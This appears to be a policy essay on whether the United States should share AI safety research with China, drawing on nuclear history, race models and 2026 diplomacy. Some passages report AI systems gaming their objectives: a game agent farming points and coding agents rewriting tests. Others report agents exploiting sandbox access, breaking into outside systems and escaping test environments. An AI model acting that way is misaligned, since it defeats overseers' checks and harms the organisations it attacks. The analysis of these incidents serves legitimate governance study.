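Earlier scholars mostly explained these decisions by what the sharing country wanted. Helping a new nuclear state with safety could look like approval of its weapons, encourage others to build their own, and be unpopular at home. Ding agrees that these motives matter, but argues that earlier scholars overlooked whether the technology can be shared without giving away secrets.

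His argument starts with the difference between an idea and a working system. An American scientist can explain in a few sentences that a weapon should not work until someone enters a code. A foreign listener can then design a lock without learning how American warheads are built. A lock deep inside a warhead is much harder to explain, because its designer has to know how the warhead works. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning engineers learn it through practice and can't easily write it down. To pass it on, they have to work alongside the other country's engineers, and each side then risks revealing its own designs.

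Ding's solution to this danger is the same close contact that creates it. Scientists who have worked together for years learn what they can discuss safely and come to trust that the other side is not trying to extract secrets. In his view, American and Russian scientists built enough of this trust to share complex technology, but American and Chinese scientists did not.

Four cases can't prove this. In 1994 Russia was poor and no longer an open enemy, and Americans feared its weapons would be stolen, so Washington had unusually strong reasons to help. The espionage accusations of 1999 would probably have ended cooperation with China even on simple technology. Ding also has only one case of simple technology going to an enemy. A case in which two hostile countries with no history of contact successfully shared a complex system would be strong evidence against his argument.

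### Which AI safety research is like a simple lock

Some AI safety findings are easy to pass on. An American developer can explain in a paragraph that it screens requests with a second, smaller model, or that it keeps some safety tests private so that nobody can train on them. A competent laboratory in Beijing could then do the same without meeting anyone from the company. Incident report forms and agreed thresholds for dangerous capabilities are even easier to share.

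Other safety work is more like the lock inside a warhead. A tool that monitors a model's internals for signs of deception has to be adjusted to that model, and anyone checking that it works needs access to the model. Ding's argument implies that a meter built into an AI chip would be one of the hardest things for rivals to develop together, although Bucknall and colleagues class it as verification, which they consider one of the safer areas.

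*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use nuclear history, applies Ding's argument to a proposed "Permissive Action Links for AI". A lock that lets only authorised people run a dangerous model is simple in concept, but one that works even after someone steals the model would probably have to be tied to the chips or to the model's weights. American and Chinese engineers could not easily build such a lock together without showing each other their chips and weights.

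Alignment training falls somewhere in between. Learning from human feedback seems to have spread at first more through researchers changing jobs than through papers, as one would expect from Ding's argument, because the method relies on a lot of tacit knowledge.

However, a larger share of safety research can probably be shared without close contact in AI than in nuclear weapons. A laboratory can publish the code for an AI safety method, and people elsewhere can run it, change it and learn from their mistakes on an open-weight model. The code already contains much of what a nuclear engineer would have to demonstrate in person. This may not apply to methods that only work on the largest models.

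### When safety leads to more use

Ding's argument is about whether a rival can receive a safety technology, but American officials also worried about how Pakistan would respond to having it. They feared that with better control over its weapons, Pakistan would keep them at higher readiness and the overall risk would rise. Nobody knows whether they were right, because Washington withheld the technology.

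People who feel better protected take more risks, which cancels some or all of the protection. Economists and safety researchers call this risk compensation. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because somebody else will bear the consequences. AI accidents that cross borders could involve both.

Whether sharing reduces accidents depends on two ratios. Let p₀ be the chance of an accident each time the rival deploys an AI system without the shared method, and p₁ the lower chance with it. Let D₀ and D₁ be the number of deployments without and with the method. The expected number of accidents is the chance per deployment multiplied by the number of deployments, so it falls only if p₁D₁ is smaller than p₀D₀. Rearranged, the condition is:

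D₁/D₀ < p₀/p₁

In words, use has to grow by a smaller factor than the accident rate falls. Here is an invented example in which the shared method cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%:

| | Deployments | Chance of an accident each time | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method not shared | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Shared, and use grows by half | 150 | 1% | 1.5 |
| Shared, and use triples | 300 | 1% | 3 |

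If sharing a safety method halves the accident rate, the expected number of accidents stays the same if use doubles, falls if use grows by half, and rises if use triples. A method that cut the rate from 2% to 0.1% would be much more likely to reduce accidents, because use would have to grow twentyfold to cancel the benefit.

D₀ is how much the rival would have used AI without the method, which can differ from how much it uses AI today. Suppose Chinese deployments rise from 100 to 300 after the United States shares a safety method, but would have reached 250 anyway. Without the method, 250 deployments with a 2% accident risk each would have produced five expected accidents. With it, 300 deployments at 1% produce three, so sharing helped even though use tripled.

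The condition also treats all accidents as equally bad. If greater confidence leads the rival to move AI from customer service to missile warning, each accident could do far more damage. If use grew by half and the average accident became twice as harmful, expected harm in the example would rise from 2 to 3. RAND's worry about the Chinese army is mostly that it would move AI to higher-stakes uses like this.

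There seem to be no published estimates of either ratio for AI, but some cases are easier to guess than others. Safeguards against misuse probably wouldn't lead to much more use, because Chinese developers don't appear to be waiting for them. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 even though the model did not refuse CAISI's exploit-writing tasks. If Z.ai adopted better safeguards, the main change would be that the same model refused more. A method that made AI reliable enough to choose military targets could increase use much more, because unreliability may be the main thing stopping commanders from using AI for this.

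### What models of technology races add

The break-even condition takes the rival's response as given. Economists and political scientists have tried to derive that response from models in which each competitor wants to win but also to avoid a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

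If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, s is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, that chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

In the model, sharing safety research could reduce risk in two ways. It could reduce enmity, since Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to do that. It could also spread methods that make precautions slow teams down less, so teams would gain less by skipping them. Halving how much precautions slow a team down has the same effect in the model as doubling μ, which also cuts the risk from 50% to zero in the two-team example.

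Information about capabilities is more dangerous. If the two teams in the example know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A team that finds its rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Joint testing could therefore do harm by showing each side how good the other's models are, even if neither side learned anything useful from it. But if joint testing halved the enmity between the teams while revealing everyone's capabilities, the risk would be about 42%, slightly below the original 50%.

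This model overstates the benefits of sharing because, in it, danger depends only on how careful the winner is. It doesn't allow a team to use the effort it saves on safety to build a more powerful and therefore more dangerous system.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues study what happens when developers can trade safety for performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets readers try a version of their model. Its introduction considers a case close to the question about exemptions, in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every company and government. AI would not necessarily be safer as a result, because a developer could use some of the gain to increase performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research "alone may not be enough", but still calls it plausibly very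 important and points to several ways in which more of it can reduce risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows most clearly how sharing could backfire, though it is a preliminary draft, so its exact numbers deserve less weight than its reasoning. In its model, two states compete to use a new technology first. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every round. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, use a weaker but safer version that it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1, so both would rather lose the race than cause a disaster.

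In one example, enmity is fairly low (0.3) and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses any version while the gap lasts, and if the trailing state catches up, both use only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version at once.

Suppose the leader shares a method that cuts the chance of disaster from each use from 25% to 15%. Each use is much safer, but both states stop waiting. Calculations using the paper's settings put the chance that the race ends in disaster at about 16%, up from about 4%. Waiting was so safe in this example that no cut the settings allow would bring the risk back to 4%.

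Much of this result depends on assuming that waiting leads to a technology with no risk and that both states believe it does. If AI researchers expect powerful systems to remain somewhat dangerous however long they study them, waiting is worth less, so there is less caution for a safety method to undo.

Higher enmity never makes the race safer, but it makes a safety improvement more likely to help. Bitter rivals are already using the riskiest version, so they can't respond by becoming more reckless. Sharing is most likely to backfire between states that are still being careful. An American official who believes that Chinese companies will release powerful models whatever the danger should therefore worry less about risk compensation than one who thinks they are being careful.

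This argument doesn't apply as easily to the Chinese army. Chinese commanders might be cautious with AI weapons even if Chinese companies are reckless with chatbots, and a safety method published for the companies would reach the commanders too.

### Helping the laggard catch up

Safety research sometimes improves capabilities, so sharing it may also narrow the gap between the leader and the laggard. RAND treats this as a drawback. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can be a drawback or a benefit. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners on safety, narrowing the gap makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard is tempted to gamble on an unsafe system, and narrowing the gap reduces the shared risk.

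Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. But governments have advisers, armies and months to think, so the experiment is only weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

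A leader could also make its help conditional. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself, because the laggard would lose access to the discoveries if it broke its promise. When the rewards of leading are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Published safety research is useless for such a bargain, because the leader can't withdraw it. If the pact is realistic, a government that wanted one would have a reason to keep some of its most valuable methods unpublished, although everyone else would go without them until the two sides agreed.

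## The flow of safety research between the United States and China

The United States is only partly ahead of China in AI safety research. A bargain in which the leading country trades its discoveries for the other's restraint depends on the leader having most of the discoveries. Americans publish more of the research, and American companies disclose more about how they test their models. But most of China's leading developers let anyone download their models, so American safety researchers can study them in ways that they can't study the best American models.

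### Who writes the papers

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The Observatory, a Georgetown University project, also looked at the most-cited tenth of the articles from each year:

| Authors at organisations in | Share of all safety articles | Share of the most-cited tenth |
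|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | 44% |
| China | 12% | 18% |
| Europe | 18% | 17% |

The United States and China each have a share of the most-cited safety articles that is about one and a half times their share of all safety articles. A Chinese safety paper therefore seems about as likely as an American one to be widely cited, and the United States leads mostly because it publishes more papers. However, joint papers count for both countries, which may explain some of China's success.

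These figures are rough because the Observatory used a machine-learning model to identify safety articles and left out unpublished company research and articles published only in Chinese. An earlier edition, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, put the American share of the most-cited articles at 58%. The 14-point fall between editions probably reflects the method more than any change in American research.

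The Observatory's definition of safety is also very broad. Its figures imply about 75 articles a month with Chinese authors. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which counts only papers about the safety of the most advanced systems, found nearly 15 a month over the half-year before May 2024. The periods differ, but most of what the Observatory counts as Chinese safety research is probably not about the most advanced systems.

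That narrower kind of research is growing quickly. In The Korea Times, Thorbecke cites a rise of roughly 60% in monthly papers over ten months, a figure from Concordia's 2026 report, published in July. At that pace, output would grow by about three-quarters in a year. Monthly counts are noisy, and a growing number of papers doesn't show that Americans read them.

Joint papers are better evidence of exchange. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports, from the Observatory's data, that researchers in the two countries co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. In safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner and has stayed ahead since, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign author. A ban on joint work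 with China would end that partnership but leave most American safety research untouched.

Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, and there seems to be no newer count. Their figures therefore predate the NSF's restrictions on grants and China's recent curbs on its own researchers, and the two countries may collaborate less now.

Losing research collaboration between the United States and China could do more harm than the number of joint papers implies. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* bases the finding in its title on a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers. The study covers all AI research, not just safety research. It also doesn't prove that collaboration improved the papers, because good scientists may find it easier to attract foreign partners.

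### What has crossed in each direction

Reward hacking shows the flow of ideas between the two countries more clearly than paper counts do. American safety researchers helped to develop the idea, and Chinese companies now work on it. An AI system hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the task. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game, using points to measure how well it raced. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

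Coding agents have the same problem. An agent rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to rewrite the tests. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the team concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, according to an October issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

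Advocates of sharing have mostly assumed that Chinese developers would use safety research if they received it, and this is some evidence that they would. But an agent that cheats on its tests is also a bad product, so Alibaba has a commercial reason to care. The example doesn't show whether Chinese companies would adopt a method that made their models safer but no easier to sell.

Models have moved in both directions between the two countries. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. By the autumn of 2026, roughly 70% of the models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that were adapted from existing ones started from a Chinese model, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

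That figure covers every use, so it doesn't show how many safety researchers depend on Chinese models. But interpretability researchers outside the leading American companies can rarely get the weights of those companies' models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* overstates the contrast when it says that American companies keep "even their trailing models closed" while China apparently shares its best, since Meta and others have released some models. Still, a graduate student in the United States who wants to study the internals of a model close to the frontier will often end up with a Chinese one, and the attack data that Gray Swan published covers only Alibaba's Qwen.

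Chinese researchers also find and fix flaws in software that people elsewhere use. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, researchers from two universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institute, disclosed a vulnerability in the AI agent OpenClaw and supplied a patch. Concordia also tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform* presents the first results in English. American officials can therefore see how a Chinese group rates American and Chinese models on the same tests, without any agreement between the governments.

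### What each side keeps back

American companies keep their best models' weights private, and outsiders don't know how much of their safety research they leave unpublished. They do report a good deal about testing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also described incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems, although no comprehensive federal law required them to tell the public.

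Chinese companies report much less. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the firm could match to the model, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no disclosure at all for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

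The 3.6% is compatible with Concordia's more favorable finding that five of ten leading developers had reported some safety results in the past year, because Concordia counts a company that publishes results for one model and none for its next 30. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, whose minor releases might also score poorly. Its more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

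Some Chinese secrecy comes from the state. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws found by its model GLM-5.3, and said the flaws were already public. The list has disappeared from Z.ai's website, and the company now says it will publish future findings through state databases, according to Colville. Since 2025 Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

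Open weights make up for part of this. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's test results to measure how easily attackers could hijack the company's GLM-5.2. But outsiders can't see the training data or training code of most Chinese models, as ChinaTalk points out, so they can find a fault without learning what caused it. They also can't tell from the weights whether an earlier version of the model broke out of its test environment. The technical papers that Colville reviewed describe agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes already allowed, and sometimes crashing a company's internal systems. None reports an agent escaping from a properly secured sandbox, which could mean that it hasn't happened or that nobody has disclosed it.

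A lack of funding also limits what China can contribute. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety research there has "basically no money", because China's charity rules make it hard for wealthy donors to fund independent organisations. Safety work therefore depends largely on the government and on companies that sell it as a service. If this is right, Chinese researchers could not match American output at Washington's request unless Beijing paid for the extra work.

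Even if the American government wanted to exchange test results with China, it would have trouble finding a partner. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the American and British safety institutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the association represents China abroad but doesn't appear to be set up to test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) might be a better partner, since it recently expanded its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks.

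### China's limits on exports and travel

On 7 July 2026, a week after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes the plan as mirroring the American order. A draft of the controls followed in October. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry cited the risk that non-state actors would use the technology to attack infrastructure and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

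The draft does not restrict published work, and the ministry has promised easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. Colville thinks the main question is whether those licences will be extra paperwork or a new way to control what Chinese companies release.

For unpublished work, the draft would require a licence to export a large model's weights, important intermediate versions, source code or training methods if the model meets any one of three thresholds: at least 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some measure. When the draft appeared, no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed the computing threshold, and only four had crossed the parameter threshold, according to ChinaTalk.

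Suppose Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, wanted researchers at Berkeley to look for signs of deception inside an unreleased successor of the same size. Under the Chinese draft, it would need a licence to send them the weights, but not to let them question the model over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft leaves out access through application programming interfaces (APIs). The draft is clearer and more permissive on remote access than American practice, since the June letter to Anthropic treated such access as an export. Interpretability research would still suffer, because without a licence the Berkeley researchers would have to wait until Moonshot released the model.

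Parts of the draft could also restrict security research. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and evading detection above certain thresholds, and require licences to export technology that finds software vulnerabilities. A Chinese team that built an automated attacker to test the defences of AI agents might have to check both rules before sending it to colleagues abroad.

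The interim form for registering transfers includes a question about exports "not made under contract". According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group. The phrase could conceivably also cover informal exchanges between researchers. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and on 20 November Akin's lawyers described both the list of technologies and the scope of the registration duty as unsettled.

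Beijing also has reasons to keep models open. Open weights help Chinese developers get around American limits on computing power, create demand for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. The same analysis suggests that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", with stricter control of riskier models. American safety researchers would then lose access to the most capable Chinese models first, which they have most reason to study.

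Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had also begun to limit overseas travel by people who work on advanced AI, including at Alibaba and DeepSeek. These limits may matter more for safety research than the draft on exports. Researchers can share papers without traveling, but Ding's nuclear cases suggest that complicated methods spread mostly through people who work side by side. Chinese engineers who can't travel will find it hard to teach such methods to foreign colleagues or learn from them.

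### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important meetings in AI, caused a quarrel by announcing that it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The ban covered Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. People from Huawei had contributed to the Singapore research agenda on AI safety, but under this policy the company could not have submitted a safety paper to the conference.

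The reaction went beyond the listed companies. Senior researchers resigned in protest, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology announced a boycott, accusing the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026).

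The NeurIPS organisers had mistakenly linked their policy to a Treasury Department page with broader restrictions than the conference has to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. NeurIPS apologised, blamed a "miscommunication" with its lawyers and changed the link to the list of people and companies under sanctions. It said the corrected policy was consistent with its own past practice and that of other international conferences.

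The correction narrowed the ban but did not remove it, because the conference still accepts papers only from "compliant" institutions. Exempting safety research from the export regulations would not change this, since the Treasury runs sanctions under separate rules. The episode also shows that a restriction on a few companies can discourage a whole country's researchers from taking part in a shared forum, even when the organizers intended a milder rule.

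### Whether sharing needs a return

An American official might reasonably ask why the United States should publish safety research that China can use when Chinese companies publish so few test results. Bucknall and colleagues note that a leading country can have good reason to share a technology without getting anything back, if the other side's use of it protects the leader. For example, the United States did not need similar technology from the Soviet Union in return for explaining the locks on its nuclear weapons.

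Sharing safety research with China is worthwhile for Americans, even with nothing in return, if the benefit to them of fewer accidents and less misuse of Chinese AI exceeds the harm to them from any help the research gives a rival. Reciprocity changes the decision only when the harm exceeds this benefit, but by less than the value of whatever China would send back only if Washington insisted.

If publishing a method for monitoring AI agents would benefit Americans by 5 units and harm them by 2, they would gain 3 even if China shared nothing in return. If the harm were 7, they would lose 2, so they should share the method only in exchange for something worth more than that. Reciprocity is therefore necessary only in the second case.

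An official might still hold back the first method as a bargaining chip. Suppose publishing it at once gains 3, and Beijing could offer incident reports worth another 3 in exchange. Holding out gains 6 if Beijing agrees and nothing if it refuses, so it is better only if Beijing is more likely than not to agree. The odds of agreement would have to be higher than that, because accidents can happen while the governments negotiate and Chinese researchers may find the method themselves. Chinese officials already suspect that safety talks are meant to contain their country, which makes agreement less likely.

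Thorbecke, in The Korea Times, opposes this kind of bargaining for a different reason. She worries that tariffs and chips would get in the way if safety became part of a larger deal. She wants each government to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding. Each side would take part in this exchange out of self-interest, without having to trust the other.

Americans also get some benefit in return without asking for it, though its value is hard to measure. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* notes that China now produces almost twice the American share of the world's scientific articles. Cutting ties would make it harder for Americans to follow that research or judge China's scientific ability. American safety researchers already get a comparable benefit from Chinese open-weight models, which Chinese developers would keep releasing whether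 or not American laboratories published their own research.

Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that Washington should respond to Chinese controls by spreading American AI more widely. He accepts limits on giving a rival advanced capabilities. His argument is about products and market share, so it applies only partly to safety research. If laboratories around the world used American safety tests, American ideas about what counts as dangerous would probably spread with them, but no one would owe the United States anything for using a free test.

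Requiring reciprocity makes most sense for work that one side can't do alone. An American inspector who shows Chinese engineers how a meter on a chip works has reason to expect the same access to Chinese meters, because an agreement that only one side can check is of little use to the other. According to Concordia AI, China's safety community has begun to discuss countries recognising each other's evaluation results. Neither government would accept the other's tests without some say in how they are run. But a published paper can't be restricted to countries that publish in return.

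A one-sided flow of safety research hurts Americans most when it involves incident reports. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects that Beijing would respond to a major AI accident by closing up instead of sharing what happened, as it did with COVID-19. If she is right, American companies would not learn from a Chinese accident in time to avoid repeating it. They would still do better to publish their own reports. A Chinese laboratory that reads how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment can fix the same weakness in its own, which might otherwise let its agents escape and attack an American company.

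## What Washington and Beijing agreed to share in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) described an exchange of views on risks and governance. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Geopolitechs reported at the time that diplomats and national security officials chaired it. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks stalled, and they want both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts at future talks. The two sides did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

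Washington and Beijing agreed to resume talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would work out "best practices" for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". This narrow purpose was an easy place to begin, because a criminal group with a stolen model threatens both countries.

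### The two September texts

On 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

The White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September. Its fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. China's list followed a day later. AI is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

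The two texts differ in small ways. The American text says the two countries have "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text says the two sides agree to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. This difference probably has no practical effect. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American wording does not limit the channel to AI that is smarter than people.

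The AI passages in both texts don't mention testing or research, or define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other. A week after the summit, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as something Washington would propose. The leaders seem to have agreed to set up a channel but decided little about how it would work.

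Xi had asked for something broader, saying at the White House that the two countries should "leverage respective strengths in AI rather than guarding against each other", according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". His objection to shared rules does not rule out exchanging know-how.

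### Bessent's November speech

Bessent proposed such an exchange on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

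Of these, only the channel was an agreement. Bessent said he expected the exchange on testing, and Beijing does not seem to have confirmed it. China had called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but that does not commit it to anything specific. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, published a commentary complaining that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda and has left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. If so, Bessent's list may be the closest thing to an agenda, though only one side wrote it.

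"Best practices" for testing could mean general advice, such as giving testers several weeks with a model and asking each dangerous question many times. It could also mean sharing the questions themselves, along with the prompts that draw the best performance out of the model. The first is close to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate as the safest area for cooperation, while the second involves the elicitation techniques that make them more wary of cooperation on evaluations. Nothing in Bessent's reported remarks suggests that he meant the second.

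Even the modest version could be useful, because testing before release matters most for open-weight models, and most leading Chinese models are open. But Chinese companies could already follow published testing methods, so American advice would change their behaviour only if the Chinese government pressed them to follow it.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

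The most specific result came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They would have to decide which actions are major. They would also have to decide how much a person must do, since an officer approving 200 targets an hour on a screen would be involved in every decision but could hardly judge each one.

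The military understanding is a promise about how armies will use AI, but it includes no technology to help them keep it. By contrast, when the United States explained permissive action links to the Soviet Union, Soviet engineers learned of a device they could build.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. VOA had expected a round during or around the summit, but neither government seems to have published an account of one. The Board of Trade, which the two countries created this year to manage tariff cuts, did hold its first meeting, by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

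The AI agreement did not cover chips. After the summit Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. He also called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes that might share testing procedures but is unlikely to share a safety method that could narrow the lead.

### What kinds of safety research the agreements cover

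| Item | Who has stated it | Nearest kind of safety work | What would cross the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views on risks and benefits | Both governments | None in particular | Opinions and assessments |
| Incident alerts | Both governments | Protocols for reporting incidents | Facts about an accident or attack |
| Testing before release | Bessent | Evaluations | Procedures, perhaps some methods |
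| Human judgment in command | Bessent, and Xi in general terms | Control | Principles, perhaps procedures |
| People in military decisions | Bessent | None | A promise about use |

The list leaves out alignment training, interpretability, robustness and verification. It is close to the subjects RAND considered safe, except that Bessent has added testing. It also fits MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep the dialogue modest and avoid arms-control-style negotiation.

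None of these agreements changes export law. An American company would still need the same permission to send a Beijing laboratory the transcripts of a biological-weapons test. The dialogue can still do what Bessent described, because a general account of how to test a model is unlikely to be controlled technology, and the American government could publish it.

### What an incident alert would contain

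The analysts who spoke to VOA differed on what should trigger the incident channel. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, a health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in that caused no damage would trigger an alert under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

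Neither government can send an alert about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo said both would first need rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents at home. China already has such a rule for serious cybersecurity incidents. Without a comprehensive American equivalent, an alert to Beijing may depend on whether a company chooses to report the incident.

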